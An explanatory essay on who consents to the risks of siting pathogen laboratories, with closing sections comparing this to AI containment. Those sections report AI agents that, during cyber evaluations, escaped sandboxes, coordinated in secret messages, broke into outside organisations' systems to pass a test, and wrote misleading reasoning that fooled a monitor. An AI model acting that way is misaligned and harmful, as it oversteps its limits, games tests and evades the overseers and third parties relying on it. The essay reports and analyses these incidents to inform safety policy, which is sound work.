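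Colorado State University is building the facility in Fort Collins to breed bats, which can carry dangerous viruses without falling ill. It is not a high-containment laboratory, and the university says staff will work there only at BSL-2. It will supply bats and tissue to high-containment laboratories at the university and around the country, according to Wadman (2024). Much of the most visible opposition has come from people who do not live nearby, including a national group that campaigns against animal research. In January 2026 members of Congress questioned the funding in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Paul Gosar (2026). NIH had put $10.7 million into the building and, in September 2025, set aside more than $2 million more. The building was still unfinished about a year after its planned opening, but opposition was not the only possible cause of the delay. Federal officials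 had barred the project's bat supplier from government contracts, as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

### What separates the cases?

None of these communities seems to have had a legal veto. Davis and Musashimurayama came closest to stopping a laboratory, and in both places the opponents depended on a national body that cared about local consent. NIH could easily satisfy Davis because it had six other bids. Japan's ministry had no other BSL-4 laboratory, so respecting the residents' wishes meant going without one, and the ministry became less willing to do that once Ebola made the need more urgent. In Nagasaki, the city and the prefecture supported the laboratory, so its opponents lacked the kind of elected ally that opponents had in Davis.

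Objecting early helps but does not determine the outcome. Davis's opponents organised before NIH awarded the grants. Most of Boston's opposition formed afterwards, when the university already had the money and could fight for the site. Nagasaki's residents also raised their concerns before construction but did not stop it. Musashimurayama's residents prevented BSL-4 work in a building that was already finished, because the minister still had a decision to make. A community that has missed the decision on the building may still be able to influence a permit, a designation or the first delivery of a virus.

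The effect of trust in the operator is harder to separate from other factors. The university's late disclosure in Davis gave opponents a good reason for suspicion, while Saskatoon's liaison committee was almost 15 years old when the level 4 plan came before the city. But openness may not explain why some communities opposed a laboratory and others did not. No movement against the laboratory formed in Galveston, yet Beamish, who spent five years studying Davis, Galveston and the Roxbury area of Boston, found that the three universities had presented their plans in much the same way.

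Beamish attributes the difference mainly to local political history. People in Davis saw the plan as a threat to the city's right to run its own affairs. Many in Roxbury saw it as another burden on a minority neighbourhood that the city had long neglected, while Galveston's active citizens saw it as progress. His comparison is unusually good evidence because the same federal programme reached all three places at the same time, but it covers only three places, which he chose partly for their differences. An operator's conduct still matters, since its past conduct is part of the history residents judge by.

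### Does a refusal reduce the risk or move it?

If one town refuses a laboratory and another accepts it, the first town avoids the local danger, but the risk to the world may be no lower. Opponents in Davis persuaded the city council and Senator Barbara Boxer to ask NIAID to build the laboratory somewhere else. NIAID still built both of the laboratories it had money for, at other sites.

Suppose that a share *d* of the refused work goes ahead elsewhere, and that this work is *r* times as likely to start a worldwide epidemic as it would have been in the first town. Then:

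worldwide risk after the refusal = *d* × *r* × worldwide risk before it

If all the work moves (*d* = 1) to an equally safe laboratory (*r* = 1), the world's risk does not change. If it all moves to a laboratory where an epidemic is 30 per cent more likely to start, the refusal raises that risk by 30 per cent. If only 60 per cent of the work goes ahead, at the same level of safety, the risk falls by 40 per cent, but the world loses some of the benefits of the research.

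For Davis, *d* was probably close to 1. If the university lost its grant because of the opposition, the laboratory that Davis would have had is now in Boston or Galveston. Boston is far more crowded than Davis, so the move might have slightly increased the risk. One town's refusal also does little to reduce the total when many others are willing to host. Winters and Yuba County came forward within weeks, and DHS later received 29 proposals for the animal disease laboratory that went to Kansas.

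In Japan, *d* was lower. Some work did move, and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare complained that scientists had to go abroad to study a Japanese company's candidate drug for Ebola. But foreign laboratories were giving Japanese researchers fewer chances to handle such viruses, for security reasons, according to the ministry's briefing on the 2019 imports, *感染症検査体制の強化に向けたエボラ出血熱等の一種病原体の輸入について*. Some research therefore probably did not happen at all. Without live virus, Japanese doctors also could not run a test that helps show whether a patient is recovering and can no longer infect others.

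Refusing a laboratory also protects a town less than its residents may expect. It removes the local danger from pathogens such as anthrax, but a pandemic that starts in another town can still reach them.

Fort Collins differs because the university plans to send bats to other laboratories whether or not anyone objects. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers University geneticist who campaigns for tighter limits on such research, told Yellow Scene (2024) that the "hazardous work" would take place elsewhere in the country. A local review of the bat building would therefore miss much of the danger that worries its critics. If critics stopped the building, the effect on global risk would depend on whether researchers could get bats elsewhere.

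The main reply to the displacement argument is that opponents can make the work safer without stopping it. If ten similar laboratories share the worldwide risk equally, forcing one to move to another town leaves the total risk unchanged. If residents instead win safety requirements that make a release there 30 per cent less likely, the total falls by 3 per cent. If all ten laboratories adopt the same requirements, it falls by 30 per cent.

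Conditions spread from one place to another. Nagasaki's residents asked for loudspeakers and published information about experiments because the Musashimurayama laboratory already offered both. The Government of Canada's *Community Liaison Committee* says that laboratories around the world have copied Winnipeg's model. But these are mostly ways of informing neighbours. A loudspeaker in Nagasaki does very little for people in Osaka. They benefit far more from the rules on training, audits and entry to the laboratory, because those make a release less likely. Local negotiations can produce both kinds of condition, though residents have more reason to press for the kind they can see and hear.

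Delay can also improve safety, if people use the time well. Nagasaki's committee spent years going through the university's list of risks before the rules took effect in 2024. In Musashimurayama, the delay kept dangerous viruses out of the neighbourhood, but the institute's building was 38 years old by the time they arrived.

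## Who consented to the risk, and who spoke for people far away?

No individual living near either laboratory could refuse it, and neither could anyone farther away whom an epidemic might reach, so none of them consented in the usual sense. Many took part in other ways that are easy to mistake for consent. Consultation means that officials hear or read people's views but remain free to go ahead. Representation means that someone with authority or legal standing acts for people, and it is worth more if they can choose or dismiss that person. Compensation gives people something of value for bearing a risk. Only a right of refusal lets them stop the project.

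### What each group could do

| Group | Possible gain | Possible harm | Comment? | Sue? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston neighbours | Some jobs, medical advances | Direct exposure, early infection in an outbreak | Yes | Yes, in state and federal court | No |
| City of Boston | Wages, research money | An outbreak to contain | Yes | Did not | Yes, through zoning and permits |
| State of Massachusetts | The same | The same | Yes | Did not | Partly, since permits depended on its review |
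| Manhattan residents | Jobs, local spending | Lost herds, human infections | Yes | No known case | No |
| State of Kansas | Jobs, a larger economy | Losses to its cattle industry | Yes | Did not | Yes, by not bidding |
| Ranchers in other states | Vaccines, earlier diagnosis | Infected herds, export bans | Yes | No known case | No |
| Other Americans | Vaccines, diagnostic tests | An epidemic | Yes | Only losing bidders did | No |
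| People in other countries | The same | The same | No formal role | No known case | No |

Every power of refusal in the table belongs to a government. The Boston neighbours' strongest tool was a lawsuit. *Judge's remarks irk BU biolab opponents* (Smith, 2007) reported that ten residents brought the state case. There were probably ten because a 1971 Massachusetts law lets a group of that size sue to prevent damage to the environment, according to *Standing to Appeal Administrative Decisions in Massachusetts* (2023). The ten must be Massachusetts citizens, though a municipality can also sue, the law firm McGregor Legere & Stevens explains. A New Yorker whom the same epidemic might infect could not use this law. The ten residents could not use it to refuse the laboratory either, since the most they could win was a better study.

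The public could comment during the federal review. The National Institutes of Health said it made its 2006 decision to fund the building "after... a thorough consideration of the public comments", but the decision was the agency's alone.

Some neighbours also doubted that the laboratory would benefit them. About 50,000 people lived within roughly a kilometre of the site, according to Common Dreams (2007). Carmen Nazario, a social worker who lived nearby and joined the federal lawsuit, said the promised jobs were really for "the high-level researchers that will move here".

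For the Kansas laboratory, DHS took comments on its draft environmental study until August 2008 and published them with its replies in an appendix. Livestock industry representatives attended a two-day conference about the laboratory in Kansas City in May 2019, according to USDA. DHS had chosen the site ten years earlier, so by then they could advise on how to run the laboratory but not on whether to build it near cattle.

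### Whose choice is a bid?

Kansas's offer to host the laboratory did not show that its residents accepted the risk. The offer came from the state's politicians, its university and its farm groups, without a vote of residents. Kansans who disliked the plan could only comment, sue or vote against the politicians later. A referendum would have been better evidence of what residents wanted, but it would still have overruled those who voted no, and nobody in Nebraska could have taken part.

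A state can also have good reason to bid for a laboratory that is a bad deal for the country. The 2010 risk assessment implied an expected loss of $6.3 billion to $35 billion over 50 years, spread across the whole country. If a tenth of this fell on Kansans, their share would be $0.6 billion to $3.5 billion, no more than the $3.5 billion boost that the state expected for its economy. Most of that boost was no gain to the country, because the same jobs would have gone to whichever state won. Under the 2012 risk estimate, the expected national loss falls to between $10 million and $55 million, and the conflict between Kansas and the rest of the country nearly disappears. It therefore mattered a great deal to people outside Kansas which estimate was right.

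### Should everyone affected have a vote?

If a virus could infect Londoners as easily as Bostonians, asking only Bostonians for consent needs a justification. The political philosopher Robert Goodin looks for one in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024). People who live near each other usually deal with each other more often, more deeply, more predictably and on more subjects, so it makes sense for them to decide things together. On this account, nearness matters only as a rough sign of who affects whom, so when actions have effects far away, the same reasoning favours including the people who live there.

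Goodin had reached a more radical conclusion in 2007. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, quotes and criticises the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A democracy needs an electorate, but it cannot choose its first electorate by voting, because someone would have to decide who could vote on that.
2. The best reason for including people is that the decision affects their interests.
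3. Whom it actually affects depends on which option wins. Building a laboratory may harm one group and not building it may harm another, so nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over.
4. The electorate must therefore include everyone whom any available option might affect.
5. Almost anything could be put on the agenda, so in principle nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything.

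Goodin accepts the last step as an ideal, though many readers would take it as proof that an earlier step was wrong. He admits that it is impractical and looks for the nearest workable substitute. In 2007 that was international law under which people could claim compensation for harm from decisions made elsewhere, according to a 2021 summary of his article. By 2024 he preferred a higher tier of government with limited powers, in which everyone affected across borders would vote, while local matters stayed local. Under that plan, Boston would decide about the laboratory's parking and a wider body would decide about its pandemic risk. Congress is already something like that body for a rancher in Nebraska, but a Londoner has nothing comparable.

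Lagerspetz objects that people wanted the principle for drawing boundaries, but Goodin's version removes them all. Since some boundaries are unavoidable, something else must determine where they go. It also doesn't follow that a larger electorate is always closer to the ideal. If a vote of all humanity is impossible, the reasons may also count against moving a decision from the town to the state.

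He also worries about including too many people, as when a decision affects a thousand people but a million others vote on it too. Goodin replies that people with nothing at stake will vote at random and cancel each other out. Even if they did vote at random, a million voters would typically leave a gap of about a thousand votes between the two sides, so the thousand people with something at stake would lose about one time in six even if they all voted the same way. Real voters also have prejudices and passing opinions. If 300 million Americans had voted on the Boston laboratory, a majority of 50.01 per cent would have outvoted all 50,000 of its nearest neighbours.

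Distant voters might well have wanted the laboratory, since most of them would share in its benefits and run less of its risk, so giving them a say would not necessarily have protected them. Lagerspetz thinks it obvious that only harm, not benefit, can give people a right to take part in a decision. That rule would exclude many of these voters, but not those who stand to gain from the research and would also be in danger from a pandemic.

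*The All Affected Principle*, by Angell and Huseby, examines the option of weighting votes by how much a decision affects each person. Someone would then have to measure those stakes. Goodin points out that people have a reason to exaggerate if officials ask them. Officials could not easily rely on expert estimates either, because two studies of the same Kansas building put the risk more than 600-fold apart. Goodin also points out that equal votes work best in a body with many different responsibilities, where one person's large stake in one matter balances another person's large stake in a different matter. A world assembly for pathogen laboratories would have only one responsibility, so it would lack that balance.

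Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, would keep the existing electorate but limit what it may do. Any group may run its own affairs, but it should not impose harm on outsiders, just as an individual may not injure a neighbour. Outsiders would need votes only if such harm were unavoidable. This approach suits a laboratory better than a worldwide ballot because it leads to binding rules on containment. It does not settle whether to allow a small risk that remains after every reasonable precaution. Forbidding that risk would close every high-containment laboratory, while allowing it requires an account of when a risk is fair.

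### When is it fair to put someone at risk?

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson begins with a right. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he proposes that everyone has a presumptive right not to have others expose them to danger, and asks what could override it. Actual consent from each person will not do, because anyone could then forbid anyone else to drive or to heat a house with coal, and the result would be "a society of stalemates". He tries five rules instead, each meant to repair the one before:

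1. *Someone may be exposed to a risk if a greater benefit outweighs it.* This lets a developer endanger one person to enrich another.
2. *The benefit must go to the person at risk.* This would ban most traffic, since strangers' driving does nothing for the pedestrians it endangers.
3. *Or people must share the same risk and each gain from the arrangement.* Drivers can now endanger each other, but people cannot trade one kind of risk for another.
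4. *The risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage.* Someone may live beside a factory whose products she never uses, while a factory elsewhere makes what she needs. But a society could still give nearly all the dangerous work to one class, as long as its members gained slightly.
5. *The system must also be equitable*, so that the person gets a fair share of the advantages.

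Rule 5 is Hansson's answer, which he calls preliminary. Under it, officials have to justify exposing each particular person to a risk, whereas in a conventional analysis they have to show that the risk is worth taking overall.

By that standard, a Nebraska rancher might have no complaint about the Kansas laboratory, because she gains from better vaccines and faster diagnosis and also benefits from hazardous facilities that other states host. Her case is stronger if an escaped pathogen would ruin her and nobody would compensate her. The South End residents' complaint also fits the standard well, since they argued that their neighbourhood already had more than its share of hazards. Someone in a poor country who runs a pandemic risk from foreign laboratories but cannot get the vaccines they help to produce perhaps has the strongest complaint. The Boston laboratory's work on a vaccine for the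 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would partly answer that complaint if the vaccine works and reaches people there.

Neither NIH nor DHS set out to answer this question. NIH compared the minority populations around its three sites, but both agencies mostly estimated how likely an outbreak was and how much harm it would cause. Hansson's rule would not have been easy to apply, because he does not say who should judge whether a system of risks is equitable. It also protects outsiders without giving them any part in the decision, so it addresses fairness but not the lack of consent.

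### Can a payment to the host settle the matter?

The most practical theory of siting came from research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s. O'Hare, Bacow and Sanderson (1983), in *Facility Siting and Public Opposition*, started from a puzzle: most people want power stations, prisons and waste plants to exist, and yet opponents defeat them wherever developers try to put them. Their explanation is that the costs fall heavily on a few neighbours, who know each other and have every reason to fight, while the benefits are spread so thinly that hardly anyone turns up to defend the project. They proposed that developers should negotiate compensation with the neighbours. For each neighbour:

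expected net cost = Σ *P*ᵢ*C*ᵢ − Σ *P*ⱼ*B*ⱼ − *M*

*P*ᵢ is the chance of each possible harm and *C*ᵢ its cost, *P*ⱼ is the chance of each benefit and *B*ⱼ its value, and *M* is money. A developer can make the harms less likely or less severe, add benefits such as a park or a fire engine, guarantee house prices, or pay cash. Once the total falls to zero, the neighbour has no material reason to object. O'Hare and colleagues add that the payments also test whether the project is worthwhile, because if the developer cannot afford to compensate everyone it hurts, the project costs more than it is worth.

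That test works only if everyone who might be hurt takes part in the negotiation. In one of the book's examples, a facility would cost a neighbour 10 units and the developer might pay 13. Suppose the developer gains 30 before paying, and the facility also imposes an expected cost of 40 on people far away. The developer comes out 17 ahead and the neighbour 3 ahead, so both sign, even though everyone together is 20 worse off. The payment also removes the opponent most likely to stop the project, so it may leave people far away less protected than before.

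O'Hare and colleagues say they pay relatively little attention to more distant parties. *Voluntary Siting of Noxious Facilities* (Kunreuther 1995) likewise describes a host community that believes it bears most of the costs and risks while others get the benefits. That description fits a waste dump, but with pandemic influenza or foot-and-mouth disease, most of the possible harm is spread as widely as the benefits. The 2010 estimate of the expected loss from the Kansas laboratory is about $20 to $110 per American over 50 years, too little to prompt many people to take legal action. Ranchers had far more at stake, and they had associations to speak for them.

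In Kansas most of the money actually flowed the other way, from the state to the project.

Paying communities to host hazardous facilities has a poor record, even for waste sites. Massachusetts provided for such payments in a 1980 hazardous waste law, and other states followed, but these schemes rarely produced agreements with host communities, according to Linnerooth-Bayer and Fitzgerald (1996). Their paper, *Conflicting Views on Fair Siting Processes*, attributes this to disagreement about what is fair. Some people think a deal is fair if both sides freely accept it. Others would rather have experts choose the safest site, and others see payment as exploiting the poor. When a Native American tribe in Oregon agreed to discuss storing spent nuclear fuel, a critic called it "bribery". The National Research Council has suggested that for dangers people dread, fairness may depend more on sharing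 the risk and on how officials allocate it than on compensation.

Howard Kunreuther and others drew up broader guidelines, the Facility Siting Credo, at a workshop in 1990. Kunreuther, Fitzgerald and Aarts (1993), in *Siting Noxious Facilities*, tested it by surveying people involved in 29 waste disputes. The Regulatory Review's *Howard Kunreuther and the Facility Siting Credo* (2024) lists all fourteen points, which include seeking volunteers, considering a competition, building trust, guaranteeing strict safety standards and making the host community better off. DHS's contest followed several points, including the first two of these. The points that might help people outside the host community are broad participation, "geographic fairness" and a full response to a facility's drawbacks, but none requires their agreement.

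O'Hare and colleagues doubted that cash would work with scattered opponents, because paying them looks like an attempt to buy their principles and there is no practical way to get the money to them. They thought a developer could sometimes remove the harm instead. When a dam in Wyoming threatened to lower a river that fed a whooping crane refuge, the developer bought enough water rights to keep the flow at the refuge unchanged. For a pathogen laboratory, the nearest equivalents are better containment and faster detection of an outbreak, which protect a rancher in Nebraska without anyone having to identify and pay her.

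### Were the neighbours just saying "not in my backyard"?

When lawyers argued the Boston case before the state's highest court on September 5, 2007, Chief Justice Margaret Marshall said, "It sounds in the context of this case rather like a NIMBY case" ("not in my backyard"). She thought such a laboratory would inevitably be near a medical research centre, where the scientists are. Douglas Wilkins, the residents' lawyer, told her that his clients just wanted to be safe and that he did not accept her assumption. Klare Allen called the remark "very insulting", because the opponents had been careful to say that the laboratory should not be built anywhere.

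The charge implies that the objectors would have been content to see the laboratory in someone else's neighbourhood, and the evidence for that is mixed. Allen's answer contradicts it, but the lawsuit sought a study of less crowded sites. Félix Arroyo, a city councillor who wanted to ban BSL-4 laboratories from Boston, complained that the country had "so much deserted territory". Other critics had no obvious local motive. George Annas, a professor of health law at Boston University, made an argument that would apply to remote sites too. According to Common Dreams, he told a conference that the need for new laboratories of this kind was overstated and that they created at least as much danger as they removed.

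People can be right about a flaw whatever their reasons for looking. The worst-case study that the neighbours attacked had left out contagion, the main way the laboratory could harm people outside Boston. The neighbours had enough at stake to read the report closely and pay for a lawsuit, while a resident of Chicago did not. Marshall's court ruled in the neighbours' favour three months after the hearing.

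Their distrust of the experts was also reasonable. Hansson argues that when experts give a very low probability of harm, the chance that they are wrong may be most of the danger for everyone else. NIH called the risk negligible in 2006, and the scientists who reviewed its next study found that study unsound.

Linnerooth-Bayer and Fitzgerald add that self-interest cannot explain why people now commonly oppose facilities far from their homes. O'Hare and colleagues did explain opposition by self-interest, but they still thought opponents were usually as sincere and public-spirited as a project's supporters. The remedy neighbours are likely to seek limits what they can do for outsiders more than self-interest does. Some neighbours would have been satisfied with a quieter site, but moving the work to another town can leave the worldwide risk unchanged.

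### The case against more vetoes

Outsiders also stand to lose if a laboratory is never built. Patients in the next epidemic have no say at zoning hearings, and many of them live in countries with no laboratory able to develop a vaccine. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) found the first Kansas assessment inadequate but still supported the country's need for such a facility. A town with a veto could deny everyone the benefits of a laboratory to avoid its own small share of the danger.

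Consent becomes harder to get with every party that can refuse. If a laboratory needed permission from all fifty states, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be only 8 per cent. Adding other countries would make it close to zero.

The search for a nuclear waste site shows how slow consent can be. In 2012 a federal commission recommended giving communities the right to refuse a storage site. Twelve years later the government still had no site, The Regulatory Review noted. Its earlier attempt to impose one at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had not worked either, after it spent more than $13 billion there.

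This argument is stronger against giving every group a veto than against giving one only to the host community. Distant patients need the research, but it doesn't have to be done on Albany Street. If another town will take an equally good laboratory, one refusal only delays the work. That delay may matter a great deal during an epidemic, but the procedures in Boston caused years of delay even without letting the neighbours refuse.

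### Who stood in for outsiders?

Congress came closest to representing people far away, at least within the United States. Ranchers in every state elect members, and Congress twice held back construction money until scientists had reviewed the risk assessments for the Kansas laboratory. It could have refused the project outright. But members also represent places that want laboratories, and the Kansas delegation campaigned hard for this one.

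The scientists Congress called in had no voters to answer to, and they noticed risks the bidding had missed. The 2010 committee warned that infected animals would carry foot-and-mouth disease across the country and cause outbreaks far from Manhattan, and that DHS's plans did not cover outbreaks on that scale. It also criticised DHS for having no comprehensive response plan drawn up with the people an outbreak would affect. These warnings served distant ranchers well, but the committee could only advise. In Boston, NIH also appointed a panel of 16 experts, in fields from epidemiology to environmental justice, according to Saris. Its members were independent, but the agency paying for the laboratory had chosen them.

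The courts indirectly helped people far away by making the developer and NIH study contagion, although the Massachusetts statute covered only damage within the state. The ruling by Spina lists a dozen friend-of-the-court briefs submitted to the state's highest court. They came from groups with interests beyond Boston, including the American Society for Microbiology, the Infectious Diseases Society of America and the Council for Responsible Genetics. In the Kansas case, livestock associations played a similar role for producers, but an association that backs a bid is not a neutral representative of ranchers elsewhere.

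According to Lagerspetz, speaking for absent people's interests may improve a decision, but those people have taken part only if they authorised the speaker. This distinction applies to nearly all of these stand-ins. American ranchers authorise their senators and any associations they belong to, but nobody authorised the expert committees to accept a risk for them.

People abroad had no representative in the approvals. Bernard Vallat of the World Organisation for Animal Health gave DHS his opinion, but he did not consent on behalf of any country. An American epidemic could spread by land to cattle in Canada and Mexico, but ranchers there elect nobody in Congress. NIH expected the Boston laboratory to run for 50 years, so some of the people at risk, both in Boston and abroad, had not been born when officials approved it.

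## Does an AI system have a site in the way a pathogen laboratory does?

An AI system needs buildings, but none of them contains the danger the way the laboratory on Albany Street contains its viruses. Training a system produces model weights, the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file. The same system can run in several data centres at once, and the people it helps or harms may live in other countries.

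Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, described the two hazards at issue in the first version of its safety policy. People might misuse an AI system to attack computers or make a biological weapon, or a system might act against the intentions of the people who built or run it. The policy covered disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In November 2026, the company's chief executive was still concerned with both hazards (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

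### Which places could a town control?

| Place | What a city or county could see | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's offices | Desks, staff and visitors | New or larger offices, though staff could work elsewhere |
| The data centre where the developer trains the system | The building and its use of land, power and water, but not the calculations | Construction of that building |
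| The data centres where the system runs | The same | Construction of that building, though the system could run in another |
| Wherever someone keeps a copy of the weights | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| The places where harm occurs | The damage, if a victim notices and reports it | Some further damage to its own residents |

An inspector walking through a data centre could not tell whether its computers were training an AI system or storing photographs. Boston's health commission knows which pathogens the university wants to study at BSL-4 because it must approve the work. A city could ask a data centre's owner to report what its computers are running, but the owner may rent them to other companies and not know.

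Someone who used an AI system to make a biological weapon would still need some sort of laboratory, which local police or health officials might find. But the laboratory could be on a different continent from the data centre running the system, and officials near the data centre would have no reason to look for it.

A national government can do more. Users lost access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5 came back in July. One order could shut off the models because Anthropic controlled the weights, but it would not have shut off copies held by others.

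### What got out in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' computers. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The companies were measuring how well their models could attack computer systems, so they ran the models without some of the safeguards in the customer versions. A laboratory accepts a similar danger when it uses live virus to test a vaccine.

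OpenAI used sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should limit what a model can affect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first connected to the internet against the rules on May 26, and agents that should have worked separately were leaving each other messages. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp its significance. They repaired the affected service and restarted the tests. Within days the agents were back on the internet, and from July 11 they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An OpenAI security alert led staff to the activity on July 19, 54 days after the first unintended connection. Hugging Face had already detected and announced the intrusion.

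The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the required answer and kept going because they had misjudged how the test would be marked, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part in the intrusion.

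This disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did not need to break out, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open. The models got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic at first managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

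In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The Anthropic incidents were much like the leaking drains at Pirbright, because in both cases people relied on a barrier that nobody had properly checked. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely depended on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed. DHS did not do some of the equivalent work in Kansas.

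Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. In September it revised that view and concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. In a simulated repeat of the most worrying incident, the model involved took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The company was cautious about applying these figures to the real world. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate.

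Neither company reported that any model weights had escaped. The models stayed on the computers where they were running, and only their actions reached the outside world. A virus in a freezer in Kansas cannot harm a farm in Nebraska, but an AI system with a network connection can cause harm far from the computers it runs on.

### Comparing the two kinds of release

For AI, containment depends mostly on network settings, access permissions and monitoring. Walls help prevent hardware theft, but they do little to contain a system with an open network connection. Unlike a virus, an AI agent may also look for weaknesses in its containment. Treating failures as independent, as DHS did in Kansas, is even less reliable when an agent can find several flaws and use them together, as OpenAI's agents did.

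An employee could carry out a copy of an AI model's weights, much as an infected worker could carry a virus out of a laboratory. Anthropic's security plans, first published in 2024, include temporary access, approval by a second person and decoy weights to expose intruders (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, however, the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to withstand. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that people were more likely to misuse one by getting round its safeguards.

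Copying an AI model's weights has no close parallel in epidemiology. An infected person usually infects a few others over several days, and immunity slows the spread. Someone with the weights can make any number of identical copies as fast as the network allows. But a copy does nothing until it runs on powerful computers, and this requirement limits the danger from a stolen model more than it limits the number of copies.

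The effects of a single running model's actions can also spread quickly. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published harmful software that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Incidents involving AI systems are easier to detect than laboratory incidents, at least in principle. A laboratory cannot go back and find a needlestick that nobody noticed, but Anthropic could search records of what its models had done months earlier. It could also restart a model from the middle of an incident. When it did this with a model that had stopped attacking after recognising that the target was real, the model carried on in most of the reruns, so its stopping may have been luck.

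Records are useful only if somebody examines them in time. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. OpenAI had monitoring software that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but had not applied it to those tests. Monitoring software can also miss incidents. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old incidents, one kind missed the most worrying case because the model's written reasoning was misleading.

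Whether anyone can recall a released AI system depends on who holds its weights. After the July intrusion, OpenAI (2026) deactivated the internal model involved, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access, which nobody could do to an epidemic. But once a developer publishes the weights, or a thief shares them, recalling the system requires finding and deleting every copy. If there were 100 copies and officials had a 95 per cent chance of finding and deleting each one, independently of the rest, they would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of deleting them all.

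Accident data are scarce in both fields, but Anthropic's figures include a count of how many times nothing went wrong, which the SARS data lack. Its first search found six runs in which a model entered a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 further runs would have about a 35 per cent chance of producing at least one more. The calculation shows how rare events add up over many tests, but it is a poor forecast because four of the six runs were of the same test, the search missed an incident, and Anthropic has since changed its procedures.

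The public knows about these incidents mainly because the companies and Hugging Face disclosed them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress that July, would require reports of certain serious events, but only those outside "structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That exception would probably cover all the incidents the two companies described.

### What happened to the AI Safety Levels?

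In its 2023 policy, Anthropic "modeled loosely" its AI Safety Levels (ASL) on the biosafety levels used for laboratories, with stricter precautions for more capable systems. ASL-1 covered systems that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its models at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for systems that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to operate and copy themselves without human help. The company promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, and to pause if its precautions were inadequate for its models' abilities.

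The policy also distinguished deployment risks, which come from people using a system, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. Containment risks resemble those a biosafety officer manages, since someone might steal the system or it might escape during internal use.

Anthropic saw a weakness in the analogy from the start. The highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, whereas Anthropic's higher levels were for systems nobody had built. The company compared this to "building the airplane while flying it".

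Anthropic then dismantled much of the scheme, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the changes. In October 2024 the company stopped using the levels to classify models and used them only for sets of safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each level in advance, because dangerous abilities do not appear in neat groups. That May, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A rewrite in February 2026 ended that unconditional commitment.

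Under the current version, from July 2026, the levels describe only the protections on existing models. For future systems, Anthropic found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and would rather developers make a strong argument that a system is safe. In the policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because it believes the world might be less safe if a careful developer paused while others continued. The same displacement problem arises in laboratory siting when a project blocked in one town moves to another.

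The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the revised policy broke promises that people had based important decisions on. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, defended it with reservations, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep. Both points have merit. A rule that its author can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient protects outsiders much less than a federal registration requirement does, even if the new rule is more realistic.

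The scheme's latest test came in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI greatly speeding up AI research, "based on what we expect from future models" (quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner 2026). A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Laboratories, by contrast, do not normally classify a virus by what they expect its descendants to do.

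On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. A pause on release reduces what the 2023 policy calls deployment risks. By itself, it would not have prevented the incidents of that summer, which happened during testing.

### Is the biosafety comparison useful?

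The comparison is worth keeping mainly because it ties the burden of precautions to the danger. A chess program does not need the security of a system that could help someone make a weapon, just as a teaching laboratory does not need chemical showers. Other developers evidently found the idea usable, since GovAI counted 11 companies that had adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic.

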